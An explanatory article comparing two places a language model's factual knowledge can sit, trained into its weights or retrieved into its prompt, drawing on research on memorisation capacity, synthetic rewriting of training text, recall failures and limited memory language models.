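# World knowledge in a language model's weights or in its prompt: training on facts versus retrieval

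## Two places where a language model's knowledge can sit

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. When it answers a factual question correctly, the fact can come from two places. The developers may have trained the model on text that contains the fact, in which case the fact is in the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Or software may have looked the fact up and put it in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Researchers call knowledge in the weights parametric knowledge, because "parameters" is another word for weights. They call the look-up method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

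World knowledge means facts about particular things, such as dates, places, names and events. Where to keep it is partly an engineering question about accuracy and cost. The choice also affects how well people can inspect a model, correct it and predict what it will do.

### How training puts facts into the weights

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, the model stores a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) outlines how a chain of layers turns the embeddings into a score for every possible next token, and how a last step converts the scores into probabilities.

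Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. The equation in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has two additions per layer: one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a feed-forward network, which works on the token's own vector. The running total is the token's hidden state. The embedding of "Paris" is the same in every sentence, but its hidden state a few layers up depends on whether the text before it was about France or Texas. Anything added to the hidden state at one layer is available to all later layers.

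The weights start out random. In training, as *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes it, the model computes a probability for each token of a real text, given the tokens before it. The average surprisal measures how bad those predictions were, and the training program then adjusts the weights to make the real text a little more likely. If the model gave the true token a probability p, the surprisal is −log₂ p bits, which is 2 bits for a probability of one in four and 10 bits for one in 1,024.

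Perplexity expresses the same score as 2 raised to the average surprisal. A model that averages 2 bits per token has a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) cautions that different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and different data give different scores, which makes model families hard to compare. Perplexity also averages over all tokens, so it does not show whether a model improved by getting better at grammar or by memorising more birthdays.

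Training does not separate facts from linguistic ability. In the sentence "The capital of Peru is Lima", predicting "is" takes some grammar and predicting "Lima" takes a fact, but the program adds both errors into one sum and adjusts one set of weights to reduce it. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) describe the result as an entanglement of facts and linguistic ability, which makes it very hard to update one without affecting the other.

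Researchers have known for some years that language models store facts in their weights. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) took T5, a model trained to fill in blanks in ordinary text, and fine-tuned it to answer questions without access to outside text. It performed competitively with systems that searched for their answers, and larger versions did better than smaller ones.

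Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining is the long first run, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Continued pretraining repeats this task on new text, usually to add knowledge. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions paired with good answers, to change what the model knows or how it behaves. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, usually comes after fine-tuning. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

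Terminology varies from paper to paper. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, for example, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) call continued pretraining "unsupervised fine-tuning". They also note that the results of fine-tuning on questions and answers are hard to interpret, because a model that scores higher afterwards may have learned either new facts or the format of the test.

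### How retrieval puts facts into the prompt

Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. Someone collects the documents, and a program cuts them into chunks, because whole documents are unwieldy to search. The simplest method gives every chunk the same number of tokens, with some overlap between neighbours. In their review *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this method fast and predictable but note that it can split a passage mid-thought. If a person's name falls in one chunk and their job in the next, neither chunk alone is enough to answer a question about what that person does.

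The program then indexes the chunks, and the indexed collection is called the datastore. A keyword index records where each word occurs, and a search favours chunks that share words with the query. For a vector index, a separate network turns each chunk into an embedding. The same network, or a partner trained alongside it, embeds the query, and the search returns the chunks whose embeddings best match the query's. Keyword search fails when the passage and the query express the same thing in different words. Vector search handles paraphrase, but Tang and colleagues consider keyword search often safer for rare tokens such as proper names and identifiers. Many systems therefore run both and merge the two rankings.

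Yang and colleagues, for example, cut Wikipedia text about events of 2024 into chunks of 1,000 tokens, with an overlap of 300. For each question, a vector search retrieved the 20 best-matching chunks. A second model scored those 20 against the question more carefully, and the system kept the top 4. The system put these in the prompt before the question, with an instruction to answer only from the supplied text. The language model then answered by picking a letter from a list of options. The four chunks can add up to 4,000 tokens for a one-letter answer, and each new question needs its own set of chunks.

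A designer has fixed every step of that pipeline in advance. In many newer systems, the model itself outputs a search request, the surrounding software runs it and adds the results to the prompt, and the model then outputs either another request or an answer. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes systems with one fixed retrieval before the answer from those in which the model controls when, what and how to retrieve.

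The instructions for such a system can be short. The main prompt in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) lets the model either answer or retrieve documents. The model may rewrite its query and search again if the documents could be better, and is told to answer once it has the relevant ones. The prompt also gives the current step and the maximum number of steps.

When the model controls its own searches, it can recover from a poor first query, which would ruin the answer in a pipeline that searches only once. But this takes more calls to the model and adds a new way to fail, since the model may not search at all. Tang and colleagues describe models as poor at recognizing the limits of their own knowledge, and a model with an out-of-date fact in its weights may well produce that fact without looking anything up.

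### One fact down both routes

Suppose the invented town of Tarnwick elects Nora Fell as mayor to replace Owen Hatch, who had held the office for twelve years.

On the training route, developers gather text that reports the result and train the model further on it. This shifts many weights slightly, so that the token "Nora" becomes more probable after the words "the mayor of Tarnwick is", but it adds no separate entry reading "Tarnwick, mayor, Fell". A single news report will probably not be enough, because a fact must appear many times in training before a model recalls it reliably, as Zhao and colleagues note. The original training data may also include twelve years of articles about Mayor Hatch. If the training works, the model can use the fact whenever it is relevant. A user who asks for a letter to Tarnwick's council without asking who the mayor is can still get one addressed to Fell.

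With retrieval, the datastore gains a chunk from the local paper, "Fell sworn in as mayor of Tarnwick", and an index entry that points to it. The weights do not change and may still make Hatch the more likely answer. When a user asks who runs Tarnwick, keyword search can match the town's name but can't connect "runs" with "mayor", while vector search has a fair chance of doing so. The chunk goes into the prompt, attention carries the name forward to where the answer begins, and the model outputs "Nora Fell". The model keeps none of this after the session ends. If the software doesn't search before the model drafts that letter to the council, the model may address it to Hatch.

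Four years later Fell loses to Ravi Soames. Whoever maintains the datastore adds the new report and removes, or at least dates, the old one, so the next search can find Soames. If both reports stay in without dates, a search may return both, and the model then has to choose which person to name as mayor.

Developers who update a model by training have to prepare new text, train again, and check that the model names the new mayor and that little else has changed. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reviews the difficulties. Repeated training is expensive. Developers can edit the weights directly instead, but this can also change facts they meant to leave alone. Training texts that contradict one another can also leave a model with conflicting versions of a fact.

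Updating the retrieval side takes far less work than updating the weights, but the model still has to use the text it receives. Augenstein notes that language models often ignore supplied text that contradicts what they learned in training, a disagreement researchers call a knowledge conflict.

The example favours retrieval partly because mayors change. Augenstein's group sorts facts into static ones, temporal ones that change over time, and disputable ones that depend on the point of view. Nora Fell's place of birth is static, so a model that has learned it will never need the correction that makes training laborious here. For static facts, the reasons to use a datastore must be different, such as the number of facts or the wish to see where an answer came from.

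### World knowledge, world models and skill with language

The mayor's name is world knowledge. A model needs two other things to answer questions about Tarnwick, and people often fail to distinguish the three when they discuss "what the model knows."

A world model is a representation of how some part of the world is arranged or behaves, from which one can derive facts and predictions. A small world model might represent a town government in which only one person can be mayor at a time. One can combine it with the news that Fell has taken office to conclude that Hatch is no longer mayor, even if no document says so. Similarly, one can use a street map to find a route between two addresses that no text has ever mentioned together. Skill with language is a separate ability, which includes writing a grammatical sentence about the mayor and recognising that "who runs the town?" is a question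 about an office.

Zhao and colleagues draw a related distinction using the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio ...". Part of what it conveys is common knowledge, that Napoleon had a mother who gave birth to him at some place and time. The date, the place and the names are specific knowledge. They argue that the two kinds of knowledge differ in more than frequency. Common knowledge carries over to other contexts because it helps with any sentence about anyone's birth, whereas the exact date helps with hardly anything else and still takes up room in the weights. They would therefore leave common knowledge in the weights and move specific knowledge to a database, in entries of the form (Napoleon, birthplace) → Ajaccio.

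In the terms used here, the common part is close to a world model and the specific part is world knowledge. The two are harder to separate than the example suggests. A historian explaining Napoleon's early career will rely on the facts that Corsica is an island and that France had acquired it only the year before his birth, and both are as specific as any date. Zhao and colleagues accept that entries of this form cover only some factual knowledge, and that a suitable format for the rest is still hard to find. One of the main disputes between those who would move specific facts out of the weights and those who would leave them in is how much reasoning depends on having them there.

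### Two meanings of "mixing in" knowledge

Mixing world knowledge into a language model can mean two different things. One is adding factual text to the training data, as in the Tarnwick example. The model learns the fact through the same next-token training as everything else, and the finished model runs the same way as before, but with different weights.

In the other sense, engineers take a vector from another source of knowledge, such as a network that has learned a vector for each entity in a database, and add it to the language model's embedding or hidden state for the word "Tarnwick". The change happens while the model is running. The text of the prompt stays the same, so a person can't find out what the vector contributed by reading the prompt. Factual text in a training set can also have unplanned effects, but at least someone can read that text.

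Knowledge can also enter a model at points between the prompt and the weights. Tang and colleagues order the entry points by depth, with text in the prompt as the shallowest and P-RAG as the deepest. Of the systems in between, xRAG compresses a whole passage into a single vector that takes the place of one token, while kNN-LM leaves the input unchanged and blends the model's next-token probabilities with a second set drawn from similar stored examples. P-RAG trains a small change to the weights for each document and merges that change into the model when a search retrieves the document, so the retrieved fact ends up in the weights.

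### Three positions

One position is that developers should train world knowledge into the weights, where the model can draw on it in any task without a search. Another is that a smaller model should look up specific facts in an outside store. The limited memory language model (LMLM), which Zhao and colleagues introduced as the "large memory" language model, learns to do this during pretraining. A third is that the model should have a separate trained memory, a large table of vectors from which it reads a few rows for each token. The main example is Engram, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

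## The case for training knowledge into the weights

Supporters of training argue that knowledge in the weights is available at every step of a model's reasoning, so nobody has to foresee which facts a task will require. A search starts from a query, and whoever writes the query must already have some idea of what is missing. If two contracts in a company's files contradict each other, an employee who knows both may notice the conflict while working on something else, whereas a retrieval system brings them together only if a query happens to match both.

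The researcher Jack Morris argued for training knowledge into the weights in *Stuffing Context Is Not Memory, Updating Weights Is* (2025), addressed to an audience of engineers. One of his complaints about retrieval was chunking, which splits documents into passages that are searched separately. A search may return several relevant passages but miss the one that connects them, and some answers follow from a whole collection but appear in no single passage. He admitted that it is hard to build a convincing test that ordinary retrieval fails for this reason.

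His other complaint was that long prompts require too much computation. In ordinary attention every token can interact with every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. Morris showed figures for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on a single H100 chip. Total output across all users fell from 10,000 tokens a second with 1,000 tokens of context per user to 130 with 128,000. A system that puts documents in the prompt does this extra computation on every request, whereas after successful training the prompt need contain only the user's question.

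Morris's position is milder than his title. When a listener challenged him, he replied that weights are an underused place to store information, but not necessarily the best one for everything. He expects future systems to train perhaps once a day and still search on every request, and he concedes that this would cost more than current systems. He also has a commercial interest, because his new company, which he described at the end of the talk, aims to build models that people can teach. In a later talk, *Scaling Compute on Context* (2026), he contrasted the broad public knowledge of current models with depth in private information and rare skills, such as programming AMD's chips.

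Advocates of continual learning want models to keep updating their weights after release. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes current systems as having two superhuman memories, the weights and the prompt, "yet no pathway connects them". The post compares the loss of the prompt's contents after each session to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) makes the more modest claim that knowledge in the weights is "essential for fluency, speed, and integration across contexts" even when retrieval is available.

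### Repetition, wording and storage

Training on a document doesn't by itself teach a model to use the information in it. Morris's team trained a model on one annual report from the manufacturer 3M until it predicted every token with certainty, which is a training loss of zero. They then asked it for a poem about 3M in the 2025 fiscal year. It answered "The passage of a passage is a poem" and stopped. Morris blamed both the raw text, which looks nothing like the tasks users set, and the update, which had narrowed the model to continuing similar documents.

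For a model to learn a fact, its training data has to repeat the fact in varied wording. "Nora Fell became mayor of Tarnwick", "Tarnwick's new mayor, Nora Fell" and "Fell, who took office in Tarnwick" share almost nothing except the fact, so a change to the weights that helps the model predict all three has to capture the fact rather than the phrasing.

Much of the storage seems to happen in the feed-forward layers, the part of each layer that works on one token's hidden state at a time. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *RING*, write out the output of such a layer for a hidden state h as a sum over its units:

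output(h) = Σᵢ SiLU(gᵢ·h) (kᵢ·h) vᵢ

Each unit i has a key kᵢ, a gate gᵢ and a value vᵢ, all vectors that training adjusts. The layer compares the hidden state with every key. The gate then strengthens or damps each match through SiLU, a smooth function that lets large positive numbers through and nearly blocks negative ones. Finally, the layer adds up the values, each weighted by its gated match. For the model to complete "the mayor of Tarnwick is" with "Nora", training has to produce keys that match the hidden state for those words and values that raise the score of "Nora". Facts are not stored one per unit, and feed-forward layers are not the only place a model can store them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) removed these layers altogether, and sufficiently trained models still held nearly as much knowledge per parameter.

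### How much a model can hold

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses a counting argument to find the minimum number of weights needed to store a set of facts. A model with W weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) possible settings. If there are F questions with V possible answers each, there are V^F possible sets of facts, and a type of model that can store any of them needs a different setting for each. Therefore bW ≥ F log₂ V. For example, a million facts with 1,024 possible answers each take at least 10 million bits, whatever the design of the network.

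Allen-Zhu and Li used invented people to measure how close real training comes to the limit. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, so that no model could guess them, and wrote them up in sentences with varying templates and order. There were 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible birth dates, so a date holds log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. The other four attributes bring the total to about 47 bits a person, excluding the name. The researchers trained models from scratch on these biographies alone and calculated from each model's accuracy how many bits it must have stored.

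The answer was close to 2 bits per parameter across many sizes and shapes of model, provided that training presented each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures it fell to about 1 bit. For a model with 7 billion parameters:

- At 1,000 exposures, 7 billion × 2 = 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. That is enough for about 300 million of the invented biographies.
- At 100 exposures, 7 billion × 1 = 7 billion bits, enough for about 150 million.

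Allen-Zhu and Li believe, but have not measured, that the English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. They put the combined text at 20.5 billion words, so their estimate assumes less than 0.7 bits of distinct knowledge per word.

Ordinary training data are also much less favourable than biographies alone. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored about 20 times less of the useful knowledge at 100 exposures. If the same factor held for the 7-billion-parameter model, it would store about 7.5 million biographies instead of 150 million. At 1,000 exposures, the reduction was only 1.3-fold. Adding a special token before every useful text, much like putting "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia paragraph, cut the reduction at 100 exposures from 20-fold to 2-fold.

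*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, which would be about 25 billion bits for the same 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained models on strings of random tokens and measured how much the trained model shortened the code needed to write the strings down. If training lowers the surprisal of a random token from 10 bits to 1, the model holds 9 bits about that token. This method measures raw storage, without testing whether the model can answer questions about the strings. Allen-Zhu and Li counted knowledge that a model can also use to answer questions, so the higher figure doesn't replace theirs.

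Work from 2026 keeps the range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and tests one of its implications. If better methods can't reduce the space that facts take up, a new model should know no more than an old one of the same size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on up to 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. Accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of size, which explained 91% of the variation. Across 100 models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.0013 a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The trend in general ability per parameter had predicted a rise of 0.0129. Small models have improved quickly at reasoning and following instructions, but not at recalling obscure facts such as the founding date of a minor institution.

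Larger models keep absorbing rarer facts, which is one point in favor of training knowledge into the weights. But a model's capacity limits how many facts it can store, and *The Cost of Compression* (2026) calculates what happens when training exceeds that limit. A fact with ten equally likely answers needs log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so a memory of 160 bits can hold about 48 of them. A model trained on more than that must get some wrong, even though it saw every one.

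### Rewriting a small corpus into a large one

Public text repeats the capital of France a thousand times, but it doesn't repeat the rules in a company's handbook that often. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write more text about the contents of 265 articles and short books, which totaled 1.3 million tokens. After continued pretraining on the original texts alone, Llama 3 8B was worse at answering questions about them than before. Training on paraphrases helped, but each further batch helped less.

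In EntiGraph, a model first lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes passages about how pairs and triples of them are related in that document. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as in the original documents. After training on this text, Llama 3 8B answered 56.2% of four-option questions correctly without seeing the documents, up from 39.5%.

With retrieval, the untrained model scored 60.4% and the trained model scored 62.6%. The test suited retrieval, since the search found the right article more than 99% of the time. Even so, training alone raised the score four-fifths as much as retrieval alone did, and it added about two points when the right text was already in the prompt.

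Rewriting helps even though it adds no information, and Yang, Band and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why. In the model, some sentences of a document link A to B and others link B to C. A learner that only memorises its training text will acquire both links but not the one from A to C. EntiGraph's generator, with the document in its prompt, can state that missing link, and the learner then memorises it too. As the generator produces more text, the share of pairs the learner has memorised rises towards a ceiling, which is the share connected by some chain of links. The resulting curve fits the measured accuracies closely.

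If this account is right, most of the combining of facts, supposedly the great advantage of the weights, happens in the generator's prompt before training begins. Some evidence suggests that trained models also combine facts by themselves. EntiGraph generates text about only one article at a time, yet the trained model could compare one author's commentary on American dentistry with his commentary on the film *Fight Club*. This is a single example, and the researchers call it artificial.

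In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) at Meta asked a model to propose ways of studying each document, such as a timeline for a history or a set of quiz questions, and then to apply each one. They compared this method, Active Reading, with others by training Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words from each. On obscure questions about Wikipedia articles, repeating the articles gave 16% correct answers, paraphrases 26%, synthetic questions and answers 48%, and Active Reading up to 66%. They then used Active Reading to turn 6 million Wikipedia articles into a trillion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on those tokens beat Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters on factual questions. The larger model has far more capacity, so it must have lacked enough varied exposure to those facts.

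*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler successor to these methods that rewrites the source text using seven fixed prompts, which ask for such things as key concepts, implications, case studies and a teacher's explanation. With the token count held equal, it matched or beat both EntiGraph and Active Reading. Much of the gain came from the amount of rewritten text. On a set of 200 Wikipedia passages, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 58% with five rewritings per passage, 71% with 27, and 91% with about 3,200. At that largest volume, even plain rephrasing reached 87%.

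Xu and colleagues tried the approach on a much larger body of new facts, about 170,000 news documents published after the model's training data ended. Their system, RING, makes a second copy of the feed-forward layers, trains the news into the copy, and uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to write out a relevant passage from memory before it answers. RING produced its first token in 0.4 seconds, against about 4 for the most accurate retrieval system. This comparison overstates RING's speed advantage, because its first token belongs to the recalled passage, which runs to about 200 tokens before the answer begins.

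The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each comparison.

| Method and test | Before training | Trained, no documents | Untrained, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph, articles and short books | 39.5 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| Active Reading, obscure Wikipedia facts | 7.4 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Active Reading, company finances | 6.0 | 26.8 | 44.4 |
| SPA, Wikipedia passages | 31.3 | 91.3 | 91.4 |
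| RING, English news, 8 billion parameters | 6.8 | 35.1 | 39.5 |
| RING, English news, 14 billion parameters | 7.3 | 41.2 | 38.3 |

Training does as well as supplying documents in the prompt when the questions ask for single facts. It does much worse on company finances, where many questions also require calculation or inference, and Lin and colleagues conclude that reading the document in the prompt still works better for such questions. The results in the table also depend on the models used, which are small. Stronger models get more out of a document. With the articles supplied, Llama 3.1 70B answered 91% of the obscure Wikipedia questions, compared with 66% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

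Training did better on questions that combine facts from several documents. On such questions about news articles, SPA raised Llama 3 8B's score from 73% to 88% with no articles in the prompt. But the model's 73% before training suggests that many of the questions could be answered without the new facts, and Tang, Wang and colleagues report no score with the articles supplied.

### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

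When a model gives a wrong answer, the fact may be missing from its weights, or the model may have stored it but failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues, at Google Research and the Technion in Israel, designed a test to tell these apart. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question there. They counted the fact as encoded if most of eight attempts at either task were correct.

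To test whether it could recall a fact, each model answered four questions without seeing the article. For the fact that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, two direct questions ask where Oasis first played, and two reverse questions ask who first played there. To pass, the model had to be right in most attempts at each of the four questions. Each model was tested once answering immediately and once with thinking, meaning that it wrote out intermediate steps before answering. The thirteen models gave about 4.5 million responses in total.

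GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34% of them without thinking, and 11 to 12% with thinking. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while failures of recall became more common. Developers usually respond to wrong facts with a larger model or more data, but Calderon said in an interview for Dickson (2026), *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, that "if the facts are already encoded, neither helps".

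Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on one of two tasks, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 92% chance on each question would pass all four only 72% of the time. But the definitions can't explain why failures are so much more common for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the rare ones.

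The result supports keeping facts in the weights, because the largest models have already stored nearly everything in an ordinary encyclopedia article. But it weakens the claim that trained knowledge is available at every step of reasoning. The models could not reliably recall a quarter or more of these facts when asked directly, and a model reasoning about something else has no question to prompt its recall.

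Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that models had failed to recall directly. It recovered only 5 to 20% of facts that were not encoded, which suggests that it mostly helps a model recall stored facts rather than derive answers from other facts. Thinking takes time and tokens, which offsets some of what a model saves by not retrieving. A model would also have to detect that its immediate answer is unreliable before it starts to think, just as a model that controls its own searches must before it searches.

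The study removes one argument for retrieval, that large models lack the facts. But it also found that a hundred words of the right article were enough to bring out almost every fact, even though they did not contain the answer. This strengthens the argument that retrieved text may help a model recall facts as well as supply missing ones.

### The reversal curse

Opponents of storing knowledge in the weights often point to the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" may be unable to answer a question whose answer is A. Next-token training on the sentence "Nora Fell is the mayor of Tarnwick" adjusts the weights to predict "Tarnwick" after "Nora Fell", but never to predict "Nora Fell" after "Tarnwick". A database entry that links the two can be found by searching for either name.

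Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*, trained models on recent facts from Wikipedia's "Did you know" column. Ordinary left-to-right models recalled the facts with 23% lower accuracy than smaller models that learn by filling in gaps using the words on both sides. The researchers attribute the difference to how much of the sentence a model can use in training.

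Calderon and colleagues found that the reversal curse persists in current models but is weaker than its name suggests. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Thinking narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. When the questions were multiple choice with four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. The link from B back to A therefore seems to be in the weights, and the difficulty seems to be in producing A when it isn't among the options shown.

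Rewriting the documents can remedy the reversal curse during training, since a passage about how Fell and Tarnwick are related can mention either one first. Yang, Band and colleagues name the curse as one likely reason why training on the original documents failed.

### Rare facts

Rarity is the harder problem. Models don't retain facts that appear too rarely in training, and the threshold depends on the size of the model. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, so the study of Wikipedia facts makes the storage of rare facts look closer to solved than it is. Li's hardest questions ask for the field and one real publication, system, employer or co-author of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not answer them reliably.

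Developers can make any fact they care about appear more often in the training data, but this requires generating a lot of text. A 300-word report on Tarnwick's election would become about 105,000 words at EntiGraph's ratio of 350 to 1, and 1.2 million at the ratio of 4,000 to 1 in SPA's largest run. Developers must also already have the report, so they could index it for retrieval instead.

Training knowledge into the weights makes more sense the more often people will use it and the longer it will stay true. Morris similarly considers a large collection that the base model has never learned a good candidate for training, but would leave small, frequent additions to searches at the time of the question. Xu and colleagues likewise recommend RING for fairly stable knowledge. They add that the model may paraphrase or distort a passage it recalls from its weights, so the recalled passage is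 a poor substitute for a citation.

One of Morris's listeners asked why a model should store specialist facts, since a lawyer doesn't memorise the whole legal code but knows how to find and use the relevant part. Morris agreed that much of what a model memorises is useless for any particular job, but he said reasoning is hard to separate from factual knowledge. He would rather have models that know their users' fields well, know less about everything else, and search when they need to.

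## The case for a small model that looks facts up

Supporters of retrieval want a language model to look facts up instead of storing them in its weights. They argue that weights store facts inefficiently and that nobody can open a network and read what it has stored. A database entry, by contrast, takes up a few bytes, and people can read, correct, delete or cite it. If the weights held only language and reasoning, and the model looked up the rest, it could be much smaller.

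Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave an extreme version of this view at a conference in June 2025, reported in BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025). His ideal was "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with a trillion tokens of context and access to every tool. He called it "sort of ridiculous" to use a model as a database, because it is slow, expensive and broken in that role. He added that OpenAI was not about to ship his ideal model. Morris's figures for 128,000 tokens suggest that a trillion would be impractical with ordinary attention, so in practice a tiny model would have to search for the few passages that matter.

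### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, gave reasons for this view in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). He said that a model acquires two unrelated things in pretraining: knowledge, and general procedures for solving problems, including the ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Karpathy would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures, which he calls the cognitive core.

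He thinks the knowledge may even do harm, because models rely on it too much and perform badly when a task differs from what is on the internet. He considers it an advantage that people are poor at memorising, because this forces them to find general patterns. He compares knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and text in the prompt to working memory. A model can give a roughly correct account of a book from its weights, but it answers much better with the chapter in its prompt.

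Karpathy guesses that a very good core might need only a billion parameters. He thinks current models are so large because their training data is mostly junk, so most of their capacity goes to what he calls memory work. Patel found a billion surprisingly high, given how quickly small models had improved. Neither had an experiment to settle the question. However, Li found that small models have improved at reasoning but not at recalling obscure facts, which fits Karpathy's view because it suggests that storing facts is a large part of why models are big.

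Karpathy said the core should keep a basic curriculum and lose the esoteric facts, because a model that looked everything up could not think in its head. His position is closer to Morris's than their slogans suggest.

### Earlier systems with an outside store

Researchers were attaching external stores to language models before today's chatbots existed. REALM (2020) retrieved text during pretraining. kNN-LM and the paper that named RAG appeared the same year. RETRO (2022) split its store into chunks and fed the retrieved ones to the model through additional attention layers.

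These systems give a model more knowledge without removing much from its weights. In the published version of *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) object that a model with ordinary RAG typically falls back on what it memorised, which its users can't control. Their example is a restaurant chain's customer service agent, which should not be able to answer questions about prescription medicine. They argue that to get such a model, developers have to stop it from memorising facts in the first place.

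### How a limited memory language model learns to look things up

The first step in training an LMLM is to mark the facts in its training text. GPT-4o did this for a small set of passages, writing each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, Birth Date) → August 15, 1769. Because GPT-4o could see a whole passage at once, it sometimes inserted a lookup that made sense only in light of a later sentence, which a model writing from left to right could not have made. To remove such lookups, the researchers briefly trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the annotations and discarded the 10% of lookups that it predicted worst. They then trained a second Llama model on the cleaned examples and used it to annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

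This produced a database of 54.6 million entries and a copy of Wikipedia with a lookup inserted before each annotated fact. The LMLM trains on that copy from scratch. Its loss is the usual one with a switch, mₜ, for each token:

L(θ) = −Σₜ mₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns it given the tokens before it. The switch is 0 for the value the database returns and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 everywhere else. The training text for the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" breaks down as follows.

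| Part of the training text | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|
| Napoleon was born on | Yes |
| Marker that opens a lookup | Yes |
| Napoleon (entity) | Yes |
| Separator | Yes |
| Birth Date (relation) | Yes |
| Marker that requests the value | Yes |
| August 15, 1769 (returned value) | No |
| Marker that closes the lookup | No |
| August 15, 1769 (the original text) | Yes |

The date appears twice, and the second copy does count, but by then the date is already in the context and the model can copy it. Training therefore rewards the model for making the right request and using the result, and does little to make it memorise the date.

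Looking facts up saves a small model a lot of capacity. If a model can store 2 bits per parameter, as Allen-Zhu and Li estimate, one with 382 million parameters holds at most 764 million bits. That is 14 bits for each entry in the database, less than the 16 bits in one of their invented birth dates, and using them all for facts would leave no room for language.

The finished model writes ordinary text until it outputs the marker that opens a lookup. It then writes an entity and a relation, the software inserts the value, and the model continues. The software finds the value by comparing embeddings, so a request for Napoleon's "Birthday" can find his "Birth Date". Exact matching would often fail because the database contains 8.5 million differently worded relations. If no entry is similar enough, the software returns "unknown".

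### Accuracy with the database

Zhao and colleagues tested factual accuracy by having their models write short biographies and measuring each model's FActScore, the percentage of individual claims in a text that a trusted source supports. The LMLM with 382 million parameters scored 31.9, and a standard model of the same design, trained on the same Wikipedia text, scored 14.0. Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large, scored 34.0. The LMLM scored about the same as the standard model in language understanding.

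The comparison with the standard model is more informative than the one with Llama 2, because Wikipedia suits a test made of biographies and Llama 2 learned from a much broader range of text. The researchers also raised the probability of the lookup markers during this test, so the result doesn't show how often the model would have consulted the database otherwise.

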